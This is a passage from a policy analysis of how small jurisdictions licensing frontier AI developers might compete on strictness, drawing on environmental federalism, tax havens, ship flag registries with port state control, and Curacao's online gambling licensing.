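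Revesz relies on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, which *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) sets out in more detail. In the model, capital moves freely between jurisdictions, workers stay put, and pollution stays where it is produced. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and a pollution limit. More capital raises wages. If a jurisdiction taxes capital by more than the cost of the services it uses, capital leaves and workers lose more in wages than the tax brings in. If it subsidises capital, the subsidy costs more than it adds to wages. Competing jurisdictions therefore tax capital only enough to cover the police, fire protection and other services it uses. They tighten the pollution limit until slightly cleaner air would cost their workers as much in lost wages as it is worth to them. Because the pollution affects no one outside the jurisdiction,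 this limit is also the best one for society.

Revesz accepts that the result depends on the assumptions. A state that profits from each unit of capital will relax its pollution rules too far in order to attract more, while a state that subsidises capital will be too strict. A firm large enough to affect prices can also obtain rules that are too lax, and a state with market power can impose ones that are too strict. He sees no reason to expect one error more often than the other, so he rejects any general presumption that states race downward.

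A small jurisdiction would license an AI developer largely for the fees, which have to exceed the cost of supervision to be worth having. It would therefore profit from each unit of capital it attracted, while the developer would have market power as one of a handful of possible applicants. In this model, an island that subsidised developers for the prestige would err towards strictness instead, but few small jurisdictions could afford to.

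One of the critics, Daniel Esty, argued that states act strategically, since each can gain by going slightly below the prevailing standard. Revesz replied that a seller in a competitive market loses money by charging less than the market price, unless that price was too high to begin with. Another critic, Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, argued that many states relax their standards to attract industry even though standards have little influence on where firms locate, so they give up clean air for nothing. Revesz answered that relaxing a standard is a loss only if the standard was right before, and that even a small influence may bring in enough business to be worthwhile. Both replies are logically sound, but the question is empirical, and some of the evidence favours the critics. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition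 between states helped spread laws that stop state agencies from setting stricter pollution standards than the federal ones.

Revesz also doubted that national standards would stop a race to the bottom if one existed, because states that could no longer compete on pollution would compete on worker safety or taxes instead. Esty called this implausible, but it seems a reasonable worry about licensing. Islands that all used the same safety tests could still compete on local presence requirements, taxes and protection from lawsuits.

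He made an exception for pollution that crosses state lines, where he thought the case for federal rules was compelling if the states could not reach an agreement. He also described how a badly designed rule can make matters worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits for the air inside each state, which gave states a reason to favour tall chimneys that sent the smoke elsewhere. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. El Salvador's clause removing liability for the use of exported AI abroad is somewhat similar, since it applies to harm that would fall outside the country.

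Tiebout, Romano and Revesz all view competition between governments favorably, but each either assumes there is no harm to outsiders or makes an exception for it. Most of the harm people fear from frontier models would fall on people outside the licensing jurisdiction.

### Why size matters

Ravi Kanbur and Michael Keen explained in 1993 why small countries undercut large ones on tax. In their model, two countries each set a sales tax to maximize revenue, and residents can cross the border to shop. A small country that cuts its rate loses little revenue from its own few shoppers and attracts many from the large country. The large country would lose more revenue by matching the cut than by letting some of its residents shop across the border.

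The same logic applies to safety rules. If California relaxed its rules to keep one developer, it would relax them for all the others already there. Gibraltar has no AI industry, so it gives up nothing by starting with loose rules. But the shoppers in Kanbur and Keen's model cross the border a few at a time, while a frontier developer is a single very large customer that either takes the licence or does not. A slight change in a small jurisdiction's rules may therefore make no difference, or it may decide where the developer gets its licence.

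The history of tax havens suggests that the laxest licensors may be well-governed places. In 2009 Dhammika Dharmapala and James Hines found that tax havens tend to be small, rich and well governed, with high scores for the rule of law and control of corruption. They argue that a low tax rate attracts investment only where investors trust the courts and the government, so a badly governed country would gain little by offering one.

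If AI licensing works in a similar way, the jurisdictions that succeed at it will be well-governed places like Bermuda, not places where an official sells certificates for cash. That makes corruption less of a concern, but good governance at home may not protect other countries. Tax havens govern well for their residents and investors while other countries' treasuries lose revenue. Similarly, a developer wants honest courts to protect its contracts but may not want a demanding safety inspector.

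Small jurisdictions can also make credible promises that large ones cannot. Delaware took an average of 17 per cent of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000. According to Romano, this dependence reassures companies that Delaware will keep its law up to date, because it would lose too much revenue if they left. Many other states collect more from incorporation fees but depend on them less. An island that depended on AI licence fees could make a similar promise to developers. The effect on the rest of the world would depend on whether developers want a licence that others trust or one that is easy to keep.

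### What buyers and large markets pay for strictness

In an invented example, several islands license frontier developers for the same fee and differ only in strictness, which runs from 0 to 10. Each point of strictness costs the developer $20 million a year in testing, security and delay, and cuts the expected worldwide harm from its models by $90 million a year. The licensing island bears 0.1 per cent of that harm.

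Each point of strictness is worth $70 million more to the world than it costs, so the best strictness is 10. But each point reduces the island's own expected harm by only $90,000. Lowering strictness from 10 to 0 would add $900 million a year to the world's expected harm and $900,000 to the island's. An island that considered only its own residents would accept this for any extra income above $900,000 a year.

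A large country that hosted the developer and counted the developer's costs as its own would decide differently. It would want strict rules once it bore more than two-ninths of the harm, because its share of the $90 million would then exceed the developer's $20 million cost.

The developer compares the cost of each point with what it gets in return.

| What buyers and the large market do | Licence the developer prefers | Developer's yearly gain, compared with strictness 0 and no access to the large market |
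|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay $5m more per point | 0 | None |
| Buyers pay $25m more per point | 10 | $50m |
| Buyers pay $5m per point; a market worth $400m admits only licences of 6 or more | 6 | $310m |
| As above, but the island certifies 6, enforces 2, and nobody notices | 6 on paper, 2 in practice | $390m |

Each added point of safety costs the developer $20 million. If buyers pay a premium of $5 million per point, the developer loses $15 million on each one and looks for the island with the laxest standard. If they pay $25 million, it gains $5 million on each and looks for the strictest. Competition between the islands therefore switches from lowering standards to raising them when the premium passes $20 million, even if the islands are equally greedy in both cases.

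A premium that high seems unlikely if buyers pay only to protect themselves. Even perfectly informed buyers would together have to bear more than 22 per cent of the harm before protection was worth $20 million a point to them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give two reasons to expect a lower premium. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, just as airline passengers can't judge the software that flies the plane. Some victims are also not customers. In 2018, for example, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could have endangered pedestrians as well as the people inside.

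They also argue that being careful is expensive when the first company to release a product gains an advantage, since much of the cost then comes from delay. They admit that this advantage may not exist, and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A bank or a ministry choosing an AI supplier today can hire people to examine the supplier, and might pay something extra for a licensed one if the licence made that work unnecessary. Some premium for strictness is therefore plausible, but a premium large enough to cover the whole cost of being careful is much less likely.

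The large market in the third row leads all the islands to settle at a standard of 6, which the buyers' premium alone does not do. A licence at 6 costs the developer $90 million a year after that premium and gives it access worth $400 million, a net gain of $310 million. No island can attract the developer by moving away from 6, because a licence at 7 would reduce that gain to $295 million and one at 5 would lose it the market.

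The recognition threshold is therefore both the floor and the ceiling, so the large market in effect sets the standard for everyone. It could have set a higher threshold, since at 10 the developer would still gain $250 million a year and would comply. A small market has much less power. If access were worth $80 million, the developer would give it up rather than meet a threshold of 6. Under a well-chosen threshold, competition between islands does little harm, but it also does little good because it never raises the standard above the threshold.

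That result depends on the certificate being true. Suppose one island certifies 6 but enforces only 2. The developer keeps the $400 million market and the $30 million that buyers pay for six points, and spends $40 million on the two it meets. It gains $390 million, which is $80 million more than on an honest island. The world's expected harm rises by $360 million a year, of which the island bears $360,000. There is also no reason to stop at 2, because the developer would gain $430 million with no enforcement at all.

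The islands' rulebooks would still look identical, but the islands would now be competing over enforcement. For AI, this is probably the more likely form of a race to the bottom. Anyone in Brussels or Washington can read Gibraltar's rules online, but they would have to repeat much of its inspectors' work to learn whether the inspectors examined a training run properly.

The example's least secure assumption is that people can measure strictness and convert it into dollars of harm prevented. Nobody knows how much harm a given safety test prevents. If a point of strictness prevented only $10 million of harm instead of $90 million, strict licences would waste money, and a developer that chose the laxest island would make the world better off. Revesz's warning that governments can also over-regulate applies here. But the uncertainty doesn't improve an island's incentives, because the island bears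 little of the harm in either case.

### What a licensor has to lose

Sooner or later somebody may notice the false certificate, and a licensor with a valuable reputation has to take that into account.

In another invented example, an established licensor has a franchise value of $500 million, and a doubtful developer applies whose future fees are worth $100 million. If the licensor refuses, it is certain to keep its $500 million. If it accepts, it has $600 million unless a scandal destroys all trust in the licence, in which case it loses both sums. It therefore gains on average by accepting if the chance of such a scandal is below one in six, since five-sixths of $600 million is $500 million.

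A newcomer has no franchise value to lose, so it gains by accepting the $100 million unless exposure is certain.

The break-even chance of a scandal also depends on when the developer pays and how far ahead ministers look. If the doubtful developer paid its $100 million in advance, the established licensor would keep that money after a scandal, and the break-even chance would rise from one in six to one in five. If, in addition, the ministers who decide cared only about the $200 million of existing fees due before they left office, it would rise to one in two.

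Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, reach a similar result with a model of users, AI developers and regulators. Members of each group gradually copy those in the group who do best. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators whether to do their job properly. Regulators receive their funding when users adopt the system.

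In the basic version, a regulator that does its job is worse off than one that cuts corners, by c + x(1 − y)v, where c is the cost of making rules and monitoring developers, v is the cost of punishing an offender, x is the share of users who trust the system, and y is the share of developers who comply. This sum is always positive, so regulators always cut corners, however severe the punishment for developers.

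Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse to trust systems whose regulator has a bad one. A lax regulator now loses its funding. A regulator that does its job properly receives bx, where b is the funding from a user who adopts the system, and regulators behave well if bx exceeds the costs. Their other remedy, having a government reward regulators for catching offenders, produces some safe development and some trust, as long as the system isn't too risky for users.

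The term bx has much the same effect as franchise value. It helps only if users know which regulators are lax, which is a doubtful assumption for AI. Bank failures expose a bad supervisor, but serious AI incidents are rare, so a bad AI licensor might go years without one while its licence looked as good as any other. The model also treats users as the people whom unsafe systems harm. If outsiders bore most of the harm, users would have less reason to care about the regulator's reputation.

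A licensor also can't lose more than its franchise value. In the example, that is $500 million, or $600 million with the new applicant's fees, whether the developer it licensed causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. The threat of ruin therefore makes the licensor careful about scandals, but no more careful about very large ones than about those just big enough to put it out of business.

Every AI licensor would start as a newcomer with no reputation in AI licensing to lose, so the early years look the most dangerous. Bermuda and Gibraltar might be safer than some jurisdictions because they already license financial businesses. If insurers and banks connected the two kinds of licence, a scandal over an AI developer could damage those businesses too, so both territories would have something to lose from the first day. A territory with no reputation in any industry would have the most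 reason to take the applicants that others refused.

### Ten possible customers

Those calculations treat each applicant as a small part of the licensor's business. But there are perhaps ten possible licensees in the world, so a small jurisdiction might well have only two, and each would be a large part of its business.

Suppose each of the two developers pays the island $20 million a year, and the island spends $30 million a year on inspectors. If one developer leaves, the island has to dismiss a third of its inspectors or find $10 million elsewhere. Both the developer and the officials who decide how hard to press it know this, so the developer does not have to threaten to leave.

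Having few licensees also weakens the effect of reputation. Suppose two licensors each have a franchise value of $500 million, one from fifty licensees worth $10 million each and the other from two worth $250 million each. Each discovers that one of its licensees has been breaking the rules. Revoking the licence would cost the first licensor $10 million and the second $250 million. Covering up would cost either licensor nothing unless the truth came out, in which case it would lose the full $500 million.

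The licensor with fifty licensees does better by covering up only if the chance of exposure is below 2 per cent. For the licensor with two, the threshold is 50 per cent, even though both have the same amount to lose.

The imbalance would be smaller if developers also had few choices, because Revesz's point about market power applies to licensors as well as developers. The United States or the European Union could strengthen the islands' position by recognising licences from only a few of them. If it recognised only two, a developer that quarrelled with one could go only to the other, so each island could be firmer. The two might then agree to charge too much, but that seems a minor danger because the fees are so small compared with a frontier developer's budget.

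Having few licensees might help a licensor supervise them, because it can learn far more about each company when it watches two than when it watches fifty. But in the comparison above, the problem was how the licensor would use that knowledge.

### Which applicants would choose a strict licensor?

Developers want different things from a licence, though the analysis so far has assumed they all want the same thing. They might sort themselves among lenient and strict licensors in a way few people would expect.

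*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes how the owner of an idea or a technology persuades users to adopt it. The owner chooses a certifier from among several, some of which care more about the owner's interests and some more about the users'. The certifier examines the offering and decides whether to endorse it, and may demand changes first. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the offering, but its endorsement persuades more users or lets the owner charge more.

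In this model, owners of the most attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers. Users are already inclined to adopt these offerings, so their owners have less need of a tough endorsement and can avoid making concessions. Owners of weaker offerings have to accept a tougher examination to persuade users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, reports a pattern consistent with this, in which better standards went to organisations friendlier to the companies sponsoring those standards.

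For AI, this suggests that a famous developer with a good record might take the easiest licence, because customers already trust it, while a lesser-known rival might apply to a strict licensor to prove itself. Strict licensors would then supervise the companies trying to catch up, and lenient ones would supervise the developers of the most capable models, which probably pose the largest risks.

The certification model assumes that users know how strict each certifier is, and that an offering should be judged by its value to them. Neither assumption is reliable for AI. An AI system can be excellent for its buyers and dangerous for everyone else, in which case its appeal to buyers indicates very little about its safety. The developer of an appealing system might choose a lenient licensor because no paying customer has a reason to object.

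Applicants can also try more than one licensor. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, describe conditions under which sellers apply first to a demanding certifier, then to a less demanding one if it rejects them. The first certifier does not disclose rejections, so users may never learn of them. A lenient island might then license both some of the most trusted developers and some that a stricter island had rejected, and buyers could not tell them apart by their licences.

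The results also depend on how likely a rejection is to leak. There are only ten or so possible applicants, and journalists follow all of them, so a rejection by Gibraltar would be hard to keep secret. Gibraltar could also publish every rejection. That would help buyers and other licensors, but it would give a developer that expected to fail there a good reason to apply to Bermuda first.

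## What happened when countries competed to register ships?

For about a century, shipowners turned away by one country have been able to register their ships in another. A ship on the high seas needs a nationality, which it gets by registering with a state and flying its flag. The flag state enforces safety rules on board, so it is shipping's closest equivalent to a licensor. Traditional registries mostly accept ships with owners or crews from their own country, while open registries accept ships from anywhere.

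Panama's open registry dates from 1925, according to PortNews' *Marshall Islands overtakes Panama to become No 2 ship registry by tonnage*. American owners soon used it to avoid American law. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes American-owned ships that registered in Panama in the 1920s so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Before America entered the Second World War, others used the Panamanian flag to supply European allies, because the Neutrality Act kept American-flagged ships out of the war zone. Liberia opened its registry in 1948. Both countries offered low taxes and let owners hire cheaper crews from abroad.

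Most large shipowners now register abroad. At the start of 2023, foreign flags covered 87 per cent of Greek-owned capacity and 84 per cent of Japanese-owned capacity, according to *Merchant fleet*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have few shipowners of their own, together register about 44 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. Liberia had 17.7 per cent at the start of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *What the world’s biggest ship registry could mean for Cyprus* (2026). UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) lists 350 million deadweight tons (the weight ships can carry) for Panama and 318 million for the Marshall Islands. These are about 13.8 and 12.6 per cent of the world total of 2.53 billion given in Schuler's *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (2026).

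### How an open registry works

To register a ship, the owner shows proof of ownership and insurance, then pays an initial fee and an annual tonnage tax. The owner is often a company that exists only to hold that one ship, and the ship may never visit the country whose flag it flies.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to exercise effective control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register, have each ship surveyed before registration and at intervals afterwards, make sure that the officers are qualified, and investigate serious accidents. The convention places a comparable duty on states that sponsor seabed mining companies.

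A small country can contract out much of this work. LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's registry, has its office in Dulles, Virginia, and takes part in working groups of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes shipping rules. International Registries, another private company, has supported the Marshall Islands' registry since 1990. Panama runs its own registry.

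Private firms also do most of the technical inspections. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping, began by grading ships for insurers. Flag states now authorise them to survey ships and issue the safety certificates that treaties require. The shipowner chooses and pays a society from among those the registry accepts, so a strict society risks losing customers to a more lenient one. An AI licensor would create the same conflict of interest if it let developers choose and pay their own testers.

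Article 91 of the convention requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship but doesn't define the link. Each state sets its own conditions for registration. The article does not require the owner, manager or crew to have any connection with the country.

In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that other states cannot challenge a ship's nationality on the grounds that it lacks a "genuine link" to its flag state. Guinea had seized the *Saiga*, a tanker that flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The judges held that the genuine link requirement was meant to make flag states carry out their duties. A 1986 UN convention would have required flag states to take some part in owning or crewing their ships, but too few countries ratified it for it to take effect.

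If an AI licence required "genuine presence" without defining the term, each licensor would probably decide for itself what was genuine, as countries did when registering ships.

### The wrecks that brought in the inspectors

Open registries grew quickly after the Second World War and soon had a poor reputation. Their loss records in the 1960s and 1970s were generally worse than those of the traditional maritime countries, although the registries varied widely and old ships sink more often under any flag. Seafarers' unions objected to the pay and conditions on the ships. In 1948 the International Transport Workers' Federation began a campaign against flags of convenience, and dockers in some ports refused to handle ships that had no agreement with it.

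Two wrecks of Liberian-flagged tankers made open registries a problem for coastal governments. The *Torrey Canyon* struck a reef off Cornwall in 1967 and lost about 120,000 tons of crude oil. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering off Brittany in 1978 and spilled roughly 220,000 tons. Neither wreck is clear evidence against open registries, because the *Torrey Canyon*'s captain made a navigational mistake, and the *Amoco Cadiz* was only four years old and belonged to a large American oil company. But in both cases the damage fell on countries that had not registered the ship.

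Shortly before the *Amoco Cadiz* oil spill, several European governments had agreed to check working conditions aboard ships in their ports. After the spill, they extended the plan to safety and pollution. In 1982, 57 years after Panama opened its registry, the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU).

The new system still missed some unsafe ships. The Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, and the Bahamian-flagged tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002. Both had valid certificates from well-known classification societies. The European Union responded by tightening port inspections and speeding up the removal of single-hulled tankers. French courts convicted the *Erika*'s classification society over the pollution, but Spain sued the *Prestige*'s society in American courts and lost, so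 owners' private inspectors don't reliably pay for the damage when they miss something.

### How port state control works

A Liberian-registered ship in a French port is on French territory, so France can inspect it without Liberia's permission. The operator reports that the ship is coming, and the Paris MoU's shared database assigns it a risk profile based on its type, age and past faults, and on the records of its flag state, manager and classification society. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five or six months, and low-risk ships every two or three years.

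Once the ship has docked, an inspector goes aboard, checks its certificates and walks around. If the papers don't match the ship, or it looks neglected, the inspector examines it in more detail and may ask the crew to start a fire pump or lower a lifeboat. The owner gets a deadline for fixing small faults. If a fault makes the ship dangerous to its crew or the sea, the authorities detain the ship until the owner has fixed the problem. The owner pays for the repairs and earns nothing while the ship is idle. A ship that keeps getting detained can lose access to ports across the region.

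The detention rate rose from 4.03 per cent in 2024 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the number of bans rose to 19 (Paris MoU, 2026). Fire safety accounted for 16.8 per cent of the faults, and the crew's health, medical care and welfare for another 10 per cent (Paris MoU, 2026).

The Paris MoU also ranks the flags. As Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* explains, the ranking uses three years of inspections and leaves out flags with fewer than 30. It treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as the norm and allows for luck. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

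0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)).

A flag goes on the White List if it has fewer detentions than the lower limit, on the Black List if it has more than the upper limit, and on the Grey List otherwise. Liberia had 6,319 inspections, which set its limits at about 408 and 476, so its 276 detentions put it on the White List. These are some of the results in Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), with the rates calculated from its counts.

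| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White, 1st |
| Bermuda | 141 | 1 | 0.7% | White, 18th |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White, 21st |
| Gibraltar | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | White, 28th |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White, 29th |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White, 36th |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey, 41st |
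| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black, 67th |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black, 69th |

The three largest open registries are all on the White List, and so are the small British territories that might want to license AI developers. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, gives each of the five largest open registries at most one bad mark out of 19. Shipowners have a stake in how the flags they use are rated, but the European inspectors don't, and they also rate these registries well.

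Small jurisdictions can therefore compete and still keep decent standards, at least when somebody else checks their work. But the British territories had help from Britain, which monitors their registries and answers internationally for ships under their flags, and many of the Cayman Islands' ships are large, well-kept yachts.

The ranking works because inspectors see thousands of ships. South Korea has a lower detention rate than Panama but is on the Grey List, because 219 inspections are too few to rule out luck. An AI licensor with two licensees would never have enough inspections to be ranked this way. Foreign governments would instead have to examine how it handled each case, which takes more expertise than counting detentions.

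### Why some registries improved

In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre found that competition to register ships led to a race to the middle. New registries set low standards to attract ships, and many later raised them, though usually not to the level of the strictest maritime countries.

DeSombre attributes improvements in standards to exclusion, which kept low-standard ships from something their owners wanted. Port inspectors delayed ships from flags with bad records, unions boycotted ships that had no agreement with them, and some countries stopped importing fish caught under flags that ignored conservation rules. Owners then had a reason to choose a flag with higher standards, and registries had a reason to raise theirs.

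The pressure had less effect on registries whose customers didn't need those things. The owner of a 30-year-old freighter that trades between lightly policed ports saves money with a cheap flag and loses little. As the older open registries raised their standards, newer ones took on the customers they no longer wanted.

The current rankings fit this account. Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros are at the bottom, and the registries that critics complained about in the 1970s are well clear of the Black List. Registries also have commercial reasons to care about the ranking. Sierra Leone's registry promoted its best result so far, which left it on the Grey List, according to Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List*.

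A recognition threshold seems to have raised standards here, and some registries exceeded it, unlike the invented islands that stopped exactly at theirs. The Marshall Islands had only half the detentions that the White List allows. Perhaps banks and the companies that hire ships pay for the extra margin. Registries also need some margin because they can't control their detention rates precisely.

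### Sanctioned tankers and invented registries

Since 2022 Russia has moved oil in a shadow fleet of ageing, badly insured tankers, in defiance of Western sanctions. These ships needed flags, and registries new to the trade supplied them. Six registries that had flagged no Russian oil vessels before the invasion of Ukraine held 162 shadow vessels by September 2025, according to research by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, reported by The Maritime Executive. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet and therefore not a neutral source, reports that Barbados's registry grew by 177 per cent and San Marino's by 663 per cent in 2023 and 2024.

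These registries behaved as newcomers with little franchise value would. Barbados fits this pattern less clearly, because it ranks 31st on the White List. But port state control covers only ships that come into port. A tanker carrying oil from the Baltic to India need not stop at a European port, so European inspectors may never board it, and then its condition doesn't affect the flag's ranking.

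Owners could also change flags faster than governments could add ships to their sanctions lists. By September 2025, 134 ships had changed flag within three months of being sanctioned, and 85 had changed at least twice within six months, according to CREA figures in Shipping Telegraph. Euronews (2025) reported that RUSI's analysts found that many registries made little effort to identify a ship's real owner, and that the IMO had no power to stop the practice.

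The established registries reacted differently once Western governments pressured them. An October 2024 decree allowed Panama to remove ships whose owners were on sanctions lists, and by June 2025 it had cancelled 214 registrations. UNITED24 Media reports that Panama also began sharing information with Liberia and the Marshall Islands about the ships it rejected, which makes it harder for an owner to apply to each registry in turn. Barbados and Palau later removed every sanctioned shadow vessel from their registries, according to the CREA report covered in Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026).

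Panama's fleet then shrank by 15 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, from 230.5 million gross tons (a measure of volume) to 196 million, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both have better detention records than Panama, each grew by 8.7 per cent over the same period. Together they gained about 42 million tons, more than Panama lost, although some of that was new ships. Belisario Porras, a Panamanian maritime lawyer, told PortNews that the removals were one cause of Panama's decline, along with competition and the state-run registry's difficulty in keeping up with private rivals. Owners in the main market seem to have moved towards flags with better records, while owners of sanctioned ships had to look for a registry elsewhere.

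Some shipowners stopped using real registries altogether. Their ships fly false flags, which means they claim a registration that the state never gave them. PortNews' *IMO lists 587 ships under false flags* describes how criminals set up websites that imitate a maritime authority and sell forged certificates. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that the data company Windward counted 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026. One of the most popular false flags was that of the Netherlands Antilles, which ceased to exist in 2010. Zimbabwe and Kyrgyzstan, which are both landlocked, have also warned the IMO about ships claiming their flags.

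The IMO had 470 ships on its false-flag list at the end of 2025. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports 587 by late November 2026. But CREA's count of Russian shadow vessels under false flags fell from a peak of 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. Iran probably accounts for much of the difference between the two counts. Windward, which sells ship-tracking services, estimates that about 430 tankers carry Iranian oil and that 62 per cent of them fly false flags.

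Russia's count fell because European navies started boarding the ships. A ship under a false flag is stateless, and Article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it is stateless. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force used this power in the Arabian Sea for the first time, on the tanker *Soufia 1*, and confirmed that the ship was stateless. France and Britain were due to host a meeting in Paris three days later about more boardings.

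In response, 107 of the Russian ships have joined Russia's own registry since January 2025, giving them a flag that nobody could question. As ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) points out, this removes Europe's best legal ground for stopping them. The drawback for Russia is that it can no longer deflect responsibility to Comoros or Cameroon if one of the tankers spills its oil, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*.

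Weak checks by ship registries harm seafarers, among others. In October 2026 an Indian seafarers' union wrote to the IMO about the *Settebello*, a tanker registered in Palau, after an attack on it killed three Indian crew members. The owner had reportedly registered it with a forged insurance certificate, and the families were struggling to get compensation, according to The Siasat Daily's *Fake ship registries endangering seafarers, Indian union warns* (2026). This is only the union's account, but checking a certificate with the insurer it names is one of the simplest tasks a registry has.

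In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee approved non-binding guidelines on checking owners and sharing information, published as *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026).

Forged licences are unlikely to be a serious problem for frontier AI, since there are only about ten well-known developers and anyone could ask a jurisdiction such as Gibraltar whether it had licensed one of them. Flag-hopping is a more realistic worry, because a developer facing suspension in one jurisdiction could get a licence from another that was new to licensing before anyone had agreed on what went wrong.

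### What would count as a port for an AI model?

The improvement in shipping depended on ports, so the comparison with AI holds only if something can serve the same function for AI. In port, a state can inspect the ship itself, whatever the flag state has certified, and can detain this valuable asset until the owner fixes the fault. The inspecting state also often has its own coast to protect, which gives it a reason to inspect carefully.

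A model served over the internet never enters a port, so the simplest substitute for a port inspection is to test the model through the access sold to customers. A French inspector could buy access to a model licensed in Bermuda and test whether it helps with a cyberattack. That would catch some failures, but it would show much less about how well the developer guards the model weights against theft or what happened during training. If the model failed, France could try to block it under whatever access rules it had for AI services. This would resemble a port ban more than a detention, because the model would keep earning money in every other country, whereas a detained ship earns nothing.

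Data centres that serve customers are more like ports, because inspectors can enter them. They could check the locks, the access records and perhaps the monitoring of misuse. But a developer can usually serve French customers from data centres in another country, so France would first have to require local ones.

The best equivalent of a port is probably the data centre where a developer trains its models. The developer needs it, can't move it quickly, and would lose a great deal if a government shut it for a month. The host state can send in inspectors without permission from a licensing jurisdiction such as Gibraltar. For the leading American developers, the host is mostly the United States. Port state control divided inspections among many countries, so a ship rejected in Rotterdam also had trouble in Hamburg. With AI, most of the data centres would be under one government, and the safety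 standard would depend heavily on whether that government wanted to inspect them.

The United States would also have less reason to inspect training sites carefully than a coastal state has to inspect ships. France inspects tankers partly because a wreck could ruin its own beaches. A model trained in Texas might cause its worst harm in Brazil, which would have no training site to inspect.

Even good inspections at the point of sale would miss models that a developer uses only internally. A developer might run its most capable model on its own research for months before selling access to it, or never sell it. European port inspectors similarly miss shadow tankers that pass their coast without stopping.

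## What happened when small jurisdictions licensed online gambling and crypto firms?

Online casinos and crypto exchanges never enter a port either. They sell over the internet to customers in almost every country, many under a licence from a small jurisdiction where they have hardly any customers. They resemble a frontier AI developer licensed in Gibraltar more closely than any other licensed industry does. The main difference is that a crooked casino mostly harms its own customers. Customers have more reason than bystanders to care who issued the licence, so if competition between small licensors protects anybody, it should protect them.

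### Curaçao's master licences

Curaçao is a Caribbean island of about 150,000 people that governs itself within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. From the 1990s, it left most online casino licensing to private companies. Four of them held master licences from the government and sold sub-licences to casinos, with minimal oversight from the official regulator, according to Play the Game's *Explosion in offshore licence providers is a key enabler of illegal betting* (2026). A master licensee earned more with every sub-licence it sold, so it had a reason to accept doubtful applicants and little reason to expel them.

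The system hid the casinos' real owners, according to a University of Bristol study summarised in Inside World Football's *Anjouan provides go-to haven for world's regulation-adverse online bookies*. The UN's crime office and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards, accused Curaçao of enabling money laundering, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Overhauls Gambling Regulation After Years of Criticism*. Scandals implicated politicians and senior officials of the gambling regulator. A few gamblers won court cases against operators, but most of those who lost money to fraud had no practical way to recover it.

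Much of the pressure for reform came from outside. During the Covid pandemic the Netherlands made its loans to Curaçao conditional on a package of reforms, the Landspakket, and those commitments were one reason for the new gambling law, according to Curaçao Chronicle. The law firm Intelium Law also cites the threat of trade and financial restrictions. In December 2024 the island's parliament passed the National Ordinance on Games of Chance by 13 votes to 6, according to Mondaq. The law took effect on 24 December and abolished master licences. A new public body, the Curaçao Gaming Authority, now licenses each operator directly and keeps a public register. Licensees must also meet economic substance requirements, according to HBN Law & Tax's *The National Ordinance on Games of Chance* (2024).

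The new authority appears less strict in practice than its formal rules require. In September 2026, the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money used tens of thousands of leaked documents to identify about 800 owners behind nearly 650 licensed companies, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Massive Leak Exposes Owners Behind Hundreds of Curaçao-Licensed Gambling Companies*. The journalists found dozens of applications in which the authority's assessors had raised a potentially serious problem and the company had answered vaguely or incompletely, but the final recommendation was still to grant the licence. Some approvals depended on further information that the companies never supplied, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Investigation*.

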